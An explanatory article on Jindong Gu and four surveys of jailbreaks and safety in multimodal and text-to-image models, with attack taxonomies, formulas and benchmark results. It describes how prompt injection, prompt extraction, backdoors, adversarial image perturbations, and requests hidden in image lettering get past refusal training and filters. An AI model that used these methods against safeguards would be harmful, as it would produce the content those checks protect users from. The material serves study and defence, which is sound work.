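# Jindong Gu and the surveys of safety and jailbreaks in multimodal AI models

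## Jindong Gu's work and who wrote which survey

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. A multimodal large language model takes images as well as text (some also take audio or video) and answers in text. A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description. Companies that release these models train them to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Many papers study how people get past the training and the filters.

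Jindong Gu, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google, has contributed a good deal to the literature on the safety of multimodal AI models. In *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, Gu (2024) set out five requirements for what a responsible model should and should not generate, which apply to both text and images.

Gu finished a doctorate under Volker Tresp at the University of Munich in 2022. In 2023, Gu became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford in the Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's computer-vision laboratory, which now also works on AI safety. Sources differ on Gu's present titles. The undated staff page, University of Oxford's *Jindong Gu*, lists Gu as a Senior Researcher at Oxford and a part-time Faculty Researcher at Google. A speaker's biography for a summer school in August 2025, Universidad Católica San Pablo's *Jindong Gu*, lists Gu as a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford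 and a Senior Research Scientist at Google. The biography is probably the better guide because it is dated. According to it, Gu had moved from the Gemini Safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to a team called CAIR to work on the reliability of AI agents (systems in which a model carries out many-step tasks).

Gu's talks and papers fit that account. In *Invited Talks*, Gu lists talks that up to 2023 are mostly about how image classifiers and segmentation systems fail, and from April 2024 are mostly about generative models. The dblp bibliography *Jindong Gu* lists several papers on agents from 2025, including one on whether a single participant can manipulate the collective decision of a group of agents.

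Gu has also made a public statement on existential safety. In *Jindong Gu*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Gu writes that responsible development of AI is crucial for safeguarding humanity's future. The statement is very general. Gu doesn't describe how AI might cause a catastrophe, and gives only one example of relevant research, responsible text-to-image generation.

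### Authorship of the four surveys

Gu wrote the 2024 survey alone. It appeared in April of that year, and Gu revised it in September. *Safety at Scale* (2025) covers the safety of large models and agents in more than two hundred journal pages. Its lead author is Xingjun Ma, and dblp lists Gu as the twenty-fifth of 48 authors. The author list doesn't show which passages Gu wrote, so a judgement in *Safety at Scale* is weak evidence of Gu's own views.

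Xin Liu, Yichen Zhu, Yunshi Lan, Chao Yang and Yu Qiao wrote *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (2024). Gu is not an author of the survey, but published MM-SafetyBench, a safety test for multimodal large language models, with the same five people later in 2024. The survey cites an earlier preprint of MM-SafetyBench that lists only those five as authors, which suggests that Gu joined the project after its first version.

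The remaining survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024), covers attacks on models that generate text, images, video and audio. Xuannan Liu, a different Liu from the one mentioned earlier, led the survey and wrote it with eight others, most of them at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Gu was not involved.

| Survey | Authors | Gu's part |
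|---|---|---|
| *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) | Jindong Gu | Sole author |
| *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (2024) | Xin Liu, Yichen Zhu, Yunshi Lan, Chao Yang, Yu Qiao | None; Gu worked with all five on MM-SafetyBench |
| *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) | Xuannan Liu and eight others | None |
| *Safety at Scale* (2025) | Xingjun Ma and 47 others | Twenty-fifth of 48 authors |

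### How the models work

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a lemon cake to a multimodal large language model and asks what kind of cake it is. An image encoder first turns the photograph into lists of numbers that represent its content. The encoder is often CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. A connecting module then converts the numbers into a form that the language model can use, and the language model uses the converted image and the typed question to write the answer.

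Designs differ mainly in the connecting module. Xin Liu and colleagues describe three common kinds in open models. The simplest is a linear projection, essentially one matrix multiplication, which LLaVA uses. BLIP-2 uses a small set of trained query vectors to extract relevant information from the encoder's output. OpenFlamingo uses cross-attention, in which layers of the language model access the image features directly while it processes the text. Xuannan Liu and colleagues add a less direct option, in which a separate expert model first turns the image into words.

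The language model itself produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its training rests on the fact that the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise this product over an enormous collection of text. That objective does not favour polite, true or harmless sentences over others that people have written.

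Most text-to-image models in these surveys work by diffusion. During training, a program takes a real picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε in varying proportions, so that at step t

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) towards 0 (almost all noise). A network receives the noisy picture xₜ, the step number and an encoded caption, and learns to predict the noise ε; the training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new picture of a lemon cake on a blue plate, the system starts from pure noise, predicts the noise and removes some of it, and repeats this many times with the encoded description steering every step. Stable Diffusion and similar models do all this on a compressed representation and decode the result into a full image at the end, because diffusion on large images is expensive.

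A newer class of models can both read and produce several types of media. By late 2024, Xuannan Liu and colleagues had distinguished two ways of building them. One, used in Next-GPT, connects a language model to a separate diffusion generator. The other, used in Chameleon and Emu3, converts images into tokens like those used for text, so a single network handles both understanding and generation.

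### Safety alignment and jailbreaks

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. Safety alignment is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. Gu describes the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains on them much as it did in pre-training.

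Next, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model r, which gives each response a score. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training pushes up

log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to raise the average of

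r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over its own responses y. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the model as it stood after fine-tuning, and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model can find responses that score well through the reward model's errors. Researchers have used similar methods on diffusion models, but Gu notes that a good reward model for images takes extensive data and much manual tuning, and some teams skip it and train on preferences directly.

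A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its alignment or filters should prevent. For example, if a developer trains a cooking assistant to refuse all requests for cake recipes, any input that gets a cake recipe from it is a jailbreak, whether the user rewords the request or moves part of it into a picture.

Xuannan Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. The attacker looks for inputs x that maximise the expected value of S_harm(M(x)), the harmfulness score of the model's output, while keeping S_tox(x), a score for how obviously toxic the input is, below a threshold ε. In the kitchen example, the answer has to contain the recipe, but the question must not look like a request for one. Gu uses the word more loosely, for adversarial prompts that lead a model to produce inappropriate content, regardless of how innocent the prompt looks or whether the model has had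 safety alignment. The difference matters when comparing results, because researchers disagree on whether a blunt request that happens to work counts as an attack.

Both definitions also need somebody to decide what counts as harmful, and Xin Liu and colleagues doubt that the field can easily agree on that. Some researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, which automatically rates comments by roughly whether they are rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. That standard is subjective and misses many kinds of harm. Others divide harm into categories, but one scheme has eight and another has fourteen. Xin Liu and colleagues expect the meaning of safety to keep changing as the models develop.

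### The five requirements

In the survey, Gu lists five requirements for a model rather than trying to settle on one definition. The model should generate truthful content, generate no toxic content, generate nothing in response to harmful instructions, not reveal its training data, and produce output that people can identify as machine-made. Gu calls the list "not comprehensive" and says these five were chosen for their popularity and their importance to both academia and industry. The list therefore describes where the work was in 2024, and Gu does not argue that a model meeting all five requirements would be safe.

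Truthfulness covers what researchers call hallucination. A multimodal large language model may describe a fence that is not in the photograph, or recognise a bird correctly but place it on the wrong continent. In image generation, the corresponding failure is a picture that does not match its description. Gu cites a 2022 test by Conwell and Ullman, who asked for pictures of simple relations between objects and found that only about 22% showed them correctly. That figure comes from an early generation of models and is weak evidence about current ones.

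This first requirement makes the definition of safety in Gu's survey broader than the one Xin Liu and colleagues use. An assistant that mistakes a lemon cake for a cheesecake fails Gu's requirement, but Liu and colleagues treat a wrong answer without harmful content as a failure of robustness and leave it out.

The second and third requirements rule out some of the same content and differ mostly in the kind of request involved. Gu uses "toxic" as an umbrella term for sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment, and discusses social bias alongside it. Studies in the survey found that text-to-image models sometimes produced violent or sexual pictures from ordinary prompts, and often left out whole groups of people when given only the name of an occupation. The third requirement concerns people who are trying to get harmful output. Under it, Gu discusses jailbreaks, attacks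 that override or extract a developer's instructions, and attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training.

A model can break the fourth requirement without producing anything offensive. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text word for word from the language model GPT-2, and later work similarly recovered training images from text-to-image models. Gu distinguishes such extraction from membership inference, where an attacker only works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Extraction is the more serious threat because it may reveal a password or a social security number.

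Identifiability, the last of the five, means that the output should be traceable. A developer can watermark text by slightly favouring a randomly chosen set of words, which a detector can later count. Without a watermark, investigators have to rely on statistical traces. Gu reports that paraphrasing defeats many detectors of this kind and that some are biased against non-native writers of English. For pictures, investigators may also ask which model made an image and which training images influenced it most. Gu connects both questions to copyright and to holding people responsible for misuse.

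Gu extends these concerns to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. The risks in this part of the survey include wrong decisions caused by hallucination, adversarial attacks on a system's perception, leaks of private data, and manipulation of how several agents divide a task. Most are present-day problems in a more capable system, and Gu does not discuss a system that pursues its own aims against its developers. The discussion is more specific than the Future of Life Institute statement but still mainly about reliability and misuse.

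The survey's main claim to originality is that it treats text and image generation together. This brings out real parallels, since both kinds of model leak training data and produce harmful output from innocent prompts. But the division between text and images is less clear than it looks, because Gu sorts models by what they produce. A multimodal large language model answers in text, so an attack on one through a photograph belongs in the half of the survey on text, alongside attacks made only of words. The half on images covers models that generate them. For these models, adversarial perturbations (small computed changes to an input, often invisible to people) can also be used for protection, as when an artist adds one to a picture to stop a diffusion model from editing it.

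## How the surveys classify attacks

The four surveys cover many of the same attacks but classify them differently. This matters to developers because two attacks that one survey groups together may need separate checks.

### By the attacker's aim

Gu sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, and lists four classes for models that produce text. In prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions that override the developer's. The attacker can hide these instructions in data that an application passes to the model. A plug-in's supplier can also write a description that misleads the model into sending the wrong request. In prompt extraction, the attacker gets the model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which companies usually keep secret. A jailbreak gets around safety alignment to obtain harmful output. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the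 training so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. One team Gu cites got a model to produce a chosen word or sentence by poisoning only 0.2% of a dataset.

Gu notes that injection, extraction and jailbreaks differ in their intentions, while a backdoor attack is defined by taking place during training. Backdoors are hard to classify by aim because they can serve almost any purpose. Researchers have used them to make training data easier to steal, to insert brand names into answers, and to make a model refuse ordinary questions.

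Gu also points out that the other three classes overlap. An attack that injects an instruction is an extraction if it is meant to reveal the system prompt, and a jailbreak if it is meant to unlock harmful answers. Injection is then a method that can be used for extraction or jailbreaking. This description fits some jailbreaks less well. Suppose the cooking assistant from the previous section has no system prompt and refuses to give cake recipes only because of its training. Someone who gets a recipe by asking for a story about a baker has jailbroken the assistant without overriding any developer's instructions.

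For models that produce images, Gu replaces prompt injection with a class called adversarial attacks, in which a small change to the prompt or an input image makes the model draw the wrong thing. Ordinary typing errors can do this, and researchers found that made-up words could steer the image generator DALL-E 2. Jailbreaks and backdoors work much as they do for text, except that the result is an inappropriate picture or one containing an object the attacker chose. Gu observes that personalisation, in which a user teaches a model a new concept from a few pictures, can be seen as a backdoor, since a particular phrase then makes the model draw that concept.

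For images, prompt extraction instead means trying to recover the prompt that produced a finished picture, because good prompts take time and money to write. Shen and colleagues, whose work Gu describes, used one model to name the picture's subject and another to predict the stylistic terms. The victim is whoever wrote the prompt, and the attacker may never use the model that made the picture. A developer who read only the class names could easily miss these differences.

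### By what the attacker manipulates

Xin Liu and colleagues cover only models that take images and answer in text, and they sort attacks by which input the attacker alters. Malicious text includes ready-made templates, prompts that another AI model has rewritten, and wording found by automated search. They divide image attacks into adversarial attacks and visual prompt injection.

An adversarial attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x. In the standard form that Gu gives, the attacker chooses δ to increase

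L(f(x + δ), y)

where f is the model, y is the correct output and L measures how far the model's output is from y. The attacker usually also keeps every entry of δ between −r and r, for some small r, so that people don't notice the change. To force a particular output, the attacker instead chooses δ to make that output more likely. Schlarmann and Hein, in an experiment that Xin Liu and colleagues describe, set r to 1/255 or 4/255 of the full brightness range. That is one or four steps on the usual 256-step scale for each colour, and it was enough to make the open model OpenFlamingo give false or attacker-chosen answers. Other researchers have dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, jailbroke models with images that began as random noise.

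In visual prompt injection, the attacker puts visible malicious content into an image. Xin Liu and colleagues define it as adding raw text to an image, but their examples are broader. MM-SafetyBench moves the harmful phrase from the typed question into the image, as lettering or a generated scene. In a privacy test by Chen and colleagues, a false statement of citizenship added to a photograph led a model to reveal protected details about the man in it. The added words contained no request, so a check for harmful requests alone would probably have missed them.

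The survey also records who the attacker is. In ten of the fourteen attacks it compares, the attacker is the user; in three it is a third party, and in one it could be either. When a third party supplies the image, the user is the victim. Fu and colleagues built images that made a model call a tool the attacker chose while its reply still looked natural and helpful, so a filter that reads only the reply would have little to detect.

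### By where the attack acts

Xuannan Liu and colleagues follow the path of an input through the model. They distinguish four levels, which also correspond to how much access the attacker needs:

- At the input level, the attacker changes only what goes into the model. This is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees inputs and outputs but nothing inside.
- At the encoder level, the attacker can inspect the encoder, and computes an input whose encoded form has a harmful meaning. This is a gray-box attack, because the rest of the model stays hidden.
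- At the generator level, the attacker has the whole model. This is a white-box attack. The attacker can use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, or can retrain the model.
- At the output level, the attacker studies the model's responses and uses them to improve the next input. This again needs only black-box access.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety at Scale* that many multimodal large language models use CLIP encoders without retraining them. This makes gray-box attacks more practical, because an attacker can study a public copy of the encoder even when the language model behind it is secret.

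The same levels apply to text, images, audio and video, since models for each have an input, a way to encode it, a generator and an output. Gu's classes would need a new part for each additional kind of output, and the scheme of Xin Liu and colleagues would need a new branch for each additional kind of input.

Xuannan Liu and colleagues are also the source of the formal definition of a jailbreak introduced in the previous section. In symbols, the attacker tries to

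maximise E[S_harm(M(x))] over x, subject to S_tox(x) < ε

That is, the output should be as harmful as possible while the input still looks harmless. E stands for an average, used because a model may answer the same input differently each time.

Suppose an attacker wants a cake recipe from the cooking assistant. The threshold is 0.3, a full recipe has a harm score of 0.9, and a refusal has a score of 0. The scores in this example are invented.

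| Input | Toxicity score of input | Share of answers with a recipe | Expected harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct typed request | 0.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Reworded but still explicit request | 0.5 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Request written in a picture, with a harmless typed question | 0.1 | 70% | 0.63 |
| Same picture, badly blurred | 0.05 | 10% | 0.09 |

The expected harm for the clear picture is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63. The reworded request has a higher expected harm, 0.81, but its toxicity score is above the threshold, so the clear picture is the attacker's best choice.

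This result depends on what the toxicity scorer can read. A scorer that reads only typed text might give the picture a score of 0.1. One that also reads text in images might give it 0.8, and the input would then no longer satisfy the definition, even though the assistant would behave the same way. Two research teams with different scorers could therefore disagree about whether they had found a jailbreak.

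### By model and type of attack

*Safety at Scale* is much broader than the other surveys. Ma and colleagues collected 390 technical papers, about 60% of them on attacks, and divided them first by six kinds of model, including multimodal large language models, diffusion models and agents. Within each kind, they sorted attacks by type. The ten types across all the models include adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors, poisoning of training data, several ways of stealing data or models, attacks on agents, and energy-latency attacks, which waste computing time. Ma and colleagues then divided the papers on each type by the attacker's access or by the task, and finally by technique.

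For multimodal models, Ma and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from jailbreaks by their aim. An adversarial attack is meant to cause errors, such as a wrong caption, while a jailbreak targets the model's safeguards. For diffusion models, they also classify jailbreaks by whether internal or external safeguards fail. Internal safeguards are changes to the model itself, such as training that removes its ability to draw certain things. External safeguards are safety filters around the model. According to the survey, black-box jailbreaks of commercial image generators mostly target these filters.

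Using so many types has the drawback of separating similar attacks. A specially computed image can appear under five headings in the chapter on multimodal large language models. It is an adversarial attack if it produces a wrong caption, a jailbreak if it produces harmful text, prompt injection if it carries hidden instructions, and an energy-latency attack if it makes the model write at great length. The perturbed image in a method called AnyDoor counts as a backdoor because it makes the model respond to a trigger in the text.

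The surveys' labels for attacker access are not entirely consistent. Ma and colleagues call an adversarial attack gray-box if the attacker can see the image encoder, but they list *Jailbreak in Pieces*, a jailbreak that also relies on access to the encoder, as black-box. Both attacks would be gray-box under Xuannan Liu and colleagues' levels. Comparing "black-box" results across surveys therefore requires checking what access the attacker had.

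### Two attacks in four schemes

A user could get a cake recipe from the cooking assistant by uploading a picture with the request written in it and typing a harmless question. The user could also upload an ordinary photograph of a kitchen with an adversarial perturbation that makes the assistant give the recipe.

| Scheme | Request written in a picture | Photograph with a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
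| Gu | Jailbreak of a model that produces text | Jailbreak of a model that produces text |
| Xin Liu and colleagues | Malicious image: visual prompt injection | Malicious image: adversarial attack |
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | Input level, black-box | Encoder level, gray-box, or generator level, white-box |
| Ma and colleagues | Jailbreak, black-box, manually designed | Jailbreak, white-box, or black-box if built on the encoder and transferred |

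Gu's scheme puts the two attacks in one category because they have the same aim. This is sensible for a developer who wants to check the assistant's replies, because a filter that recognises cake recipes can block the recipe however the user obtained it. If the photograph instead made the assistant reveal its system prompt, Gu would call the attack an extraction, and the filter would have to look for the system prompt.

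Merging the two would be a mistake when designing a check on uploaded images. Software that reads text in pictures could find the written request, but the photograph of the kitchen contains no text. A check designed to find or disrupt tiny perturbations might not stop a clearly written sentence. Xin Liu and colleagues make this distinction, so their scheme is the most useful of the four for deciding what an image check has to detect. They also record who the attacker is, which helps because a service that lets its model open images from websites or emails has to check those images as well as the ones its users upload.

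Xuannan Liu and colleagues' levels come closest to a list of places where a developer could put a check, and they also use them to sort defences. But an attack's level describes what the attacker needed to build it, and the attack can't always be stopped at that level. For example, an attacker with full access to an open model can use it to compute a perturbation to an image, then upload the altered image to a closed model. Such white-box attacks often keep some of their effect when moved this way, a property called transferability, so a company can't dismiss them just because its own model is secret. Gu cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which images made for an open model also misled closed ones, and a study by Dong and colleagues that found the same weakness in Google's Bard chatbot.

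Attacks can also transfer between prompts. Luo, Gu and colleagues produced single images that misled a model across many typed questions, so checking the question would not reliably reveal the attack. Ma and colleagues classify attacks that rely on transfer between models under black-box access, which is helpful to a company in this position. They also separate internal from external safeguards, which is useful for text-to-image models because it shows whether an attack got past the filters or the model's own training.

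A developer would probably do best to combine the schemes, using Xuannan Liu and colleagues' levels for where attacks can occur, Xin Liu and colleagues' classes for what to look for in an image, and Gu's aims for what to look for in a reply. Some later surveys also combine several axes. The title of *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025) joins the two axes that Xin Liu and colleagues and Gu use separately. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) treats attacks, defences and evaluation as dimensions of one framework, and covers text-only and multimodal models. It also distinguishes jailbreaks from hallucinations by their intent and triggers.

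Some attacks are hard to place even in a combined scheme. Ma and colleagues describe HIMRD, a method that splits a harmful request between the text and the image so that each part looks harmless, but the model reconstructs the harmful meaning from the two. This attack does not fit well into Xin Liu and colleagues' division into malicious images and malicious text, since neither part is malicious alone, and separate checks on the text and the image could both miss the attack. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* argues more generally that combining media creates threats that frameworks built for a single medium do not capture, such as misalignment between media and risks that arise when a model fuses them.

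## Why safety checks built for text miss harm in images

Models trained to refuse a typed request often fail to refuse the same request in a picture. Xin Liu and colleagues give three reasons: attackers can generate harmful image perturbations with little computation, models follow written instructions in pictures that they would refuse as typed text, and training a language model to use images weakens its existing safety alignment.

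### How images get past safety alignment

Perturbations are cheap because a program can change an image by very small amounts. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, write the attacker's aim as finding an altered image I′ that minimises

Σ −log p(yᵢ | I′, T)

where T is the typed text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer the attacker wants. The sum is small when the model is very likely to give that answer. With access to the model, a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the sum, adjust all the pixels at once and repeat. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust. Text offers nothing comparable, since a program can't change a word slightly and has to try replacing it with other words. Qi and colleagues, whose work Xin Liu and colleagues describe, found that an attack through an image needed about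 one-twelfth of the computation of an attack through text.

Instructions written in an image get past safety checks for a different reason. Jia and colleagues point out that developers usually do safety alignment on text. If someone photographs a request for a cake recipe, the cooking assistant's language model receives image features that carry much of the same meaning as the typed words but were not used in its refusal training. The assistant can read the request well enough to answer it, but may not recognise it as something to refuse.

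The evidence for weakened alignment comes from two experiments described in Xin Liu and colleagues' survey. Tu and colleagues found that adversarial text succeeded more often against LLaVA than against the language models it is built on. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, on LLaVA's instruction data, which made the model less safe. This is probably because the training rewards useful answers about images and does nothing to preserve refusals. The model therefore becomes less safe even when a request contains no image.

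### What MM-SafetyBench measured

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which Gu co-authored, tested 12 open models from 2023. The paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

The team first ran a small experiment on LLaVA-1.5, pairing each of 300 harmful questions from three scenarios with a related image from a web search and with an unrelated one. With unrelated images, attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. Related images raised these rates considerably. The team hypothesizes that a related image activates the part of the model that connects vision and language, which developers usually train without safety data, while an unrelated image leaves the language model dominant, so it refuses.

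The full benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question is paired with three images, for a total of 5,040 image-text pairs. One image is a generated scene of the harmful thing in the question, another shows its name in black letters on a white background, and the third combines the two. The typed question refers to the image instead of naming the thing. For comparison, the team also asked the original questions as text alone. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the team found its judgements about as good as those of three engineers.

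These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. The row for eight scenarios is an average calculated from the published rates.

| Scenario | Text only | Generated scene | Lettering | Scene and lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3 | 22.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| Hate speech | 3.8 | 16.6 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Malware | 26.3 | 20.5 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Economic harm | 3.0 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
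| Financial advice | 92.2 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| All 13 scenarios | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| Eight scenarios, without politics, law, finance and health | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

The average over all 13 scenarios understates the effect of images. In the five scenarios on politics, law, finance and health, an answer counts as unsafe if it expresses a political opinion or gives professional advice without a suitable warning. LLaVA-1.5 usually did this without an image, so an image could add little. In the other eight scenarios, lettering raised the success rate about fivefold.

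Most of the increase comes from the writing in the images. Generated scenes had a small effect on average, and they lowered the success rate for malware, perhaps because a picture of malware gives the model little information about what the question means. The model still refused most text-only requests in the eight scenarios, which suggests that weakened alignment was not the main problem.

Some of the 12 models looked safe because they misread the lettering or described the image instead of answering. IDEFICS, for example, mostly avoided harm by producing irrelevant text. A model like that could become less safe as it gets better at reading. The team therefore also measured how often each model refused, and found none that combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

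Liu and colleagues also tried a safety prompt, a sentence before the question telling the model to refuse anything harmful. On a subset of 504 pairs, it reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 77.3% to 15.7%. This suggests the model could often recognise the harm in the pictures but did not apply its refusal training to them. The prompt helped other models less, which the team attributes to their being worse at following instructions. All the test questions were meant to be refused, so the experiment can't show how often the prompt would make a model refuse harmless questions.

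Researchers still use the benchmark. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of models that act as safety filters, includes MM-SafetyBench among its sources of jailbreaks.

### Do attacks on images transfer?

In *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues, with Gu as corresponding author, tested how well attacks made on open models transfer, using 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies. They tried 29 text attacks and three image attacks on 11 models, most of them from 2023, and judged the answers with Llama Guard, an open safety classifier.

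Of the image attacks, FigStep puts the request in the picture as writing, while VisualAdv and ImageHijacks use computed perturbations. Chen and colleagues computed both kinds of perturbation on MiniGPT-4 and then tried them on the other models. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | No attack | FigStep | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.7 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
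| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 34.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perturbations worked well on MiniGPT-4 but had little effect on other models, and on LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu they did worse than no attack. Text attacks transferred better between open models. Prompts optimised on Llama 2 with a method called AutoDAN raised the success rate on Vicuna, another open model, from 11.0% to 54.1%. However, AutoDAN almost always failed against GPT-4, and the best automatically optimised text attack succeeded only 2.4% of the time.

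These results cast serious doubt on the claim that images are the weak point. Perturbations may take little compute, but that is of limited use to an attacker who can't compute them on the target model. Still, the comparison with text is not quite fair, because VisualAdv and ImageHijacks left the harmful question in the typed text. Chen and colleagues think GPT-4V refused mainly because it could read the question there. FigStep removes the harmful words from the text and needs no access to any model. It raised the success rate on all five open models but failed on GPT-4V. Xin Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4V had a tool that checked images for unsafe writing, which may be why FigStep failed.

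Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give a stricter way to measure transfer. If P altered images fool the model they were made on, and Q of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is

FR = Q / P

For example, if 400 of 1,000 images fool the first model and 100 of those 400 fool the second, the fooling rate is 25%, although only 10% of all the images fooled both. Chen and colleagues calculate their percentages from all the questions, including those that a model would have answered without an attack, so their results are best compared with the "no attack" column.

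The survey also gives a reason to expect better attacks to transfer better. A perturbation can overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the model used to compute it. Attackers can reduce overfitting by randomly resizing or shifting the image during the computation, or by using several models at once. Chen and colleagues computed their perturbations on a single model, so their results don't set an upper limit on transfer. But most of the research in the survey concerns image classifiers, where a single wrong label counts as success. A jailbreak has to produce a whole harmful answer, so it is probably harder to transfer.

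### Harmless pictures with harmless captions

Text-to-image models have a related problem, because they can combine harmless images and words into a harmful picture. A picture of a bleach bottle and the word "lemonade" are each harmless, but a picture of a bleach bottle labelled "lemonade" could get someone hurt. Tong Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied such combinations in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*. Gu was the last author of the paper, which appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

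The team used GPT-4 to write candidate prompts, then removed any whose scene or words were harmful on their own. This left 1,400 prompts: 500 for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography. They ran all of them on nine models.

| Model | Harmful images (%) | Accuracy at writing parts of the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 69.1 | 48.4 |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2 | 50.4 |
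| Proteus | 62.9 | 31.4 |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1 | 37.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 44.4 | 18.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 38.2 | 16.4 |
| GlyphControl | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1 | 4.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Models that spell text in images more accurately tended to produce more harmful images. Safe Latent Diffusion appeared safest, but Tong Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its poor spelling. The models that misread MM-SafetyBench also appeared safer partly because they lacked ability.

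The rates for the two DALL·E models cover only images that passed OpenAI's own checks. About 77% of DALL·E 3's did, so roughly 52% of all its prompts led to a harmful image. GPT-4o judged the images, and it agreed with human labels on only 74% of a sample of 482. Differences of a few points between models therefore aren't meaningful, though the large ones probably are.

Filters that check the prompt or the finished image for one kind of content did badly. Prompt filters were tested on 7,000 prompts, a fifth of them harmful, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. Word blocklists scored between 79% and 80%, and OpenAI's moderation tool reached 80.3% at best. None of these filters was clearly better than letting everything through, although accuracy is a crude measure because a filter could catch many harmful prompts and still score 80% if it also blocked some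 harmless ones. The best image classifier, Q16, was right 65% of the time on hate speech, against 60% for passing every image.

Commercial services had the same weakness. Of 44 hate speech prompts, Midjourney rejected none, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Between 24% and 40% of the images the services returned were harmful.

Removing harmful images from the training data would probably not solve this. The team sampled 1,000 training images with captions and found that only 1.6% were harmful because of how the picture and writing combined. They expect the problem to remain even if that share were zero. A model that can draw a bottle and write a word can combine them. A filter has to consider both the picture and the writing. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the inputs and the finished picture with a monitor that can read text and images.

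### Newer models

The models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and later tests have had more mixed results. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on ATLAS 2025, a competition in which 86 teams tried to jailbreak multimodal large language models with pairs of images and text. In the first phase, the teams had full access to two small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. The winning team succeeded 97% of the time, and the team in twentieth place succeeded 50% of the time.

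The top 20 teams went on to a second phase with harder requests and a third model whose internals they could not see. Valid scores ranged from 17.1% to 93.6%. If the winner's score is a plain average over the three models, that team must have succeeded at least 81% of the time on the hidden model, even if it never failed on the other two. This is strong evidence that skilled attackers can still do very well without access to the target. It is weaker evidence about images, because the winning team improved on its first-phase result by moving part of its attack from the image to the typed text, which the models interpreted better.

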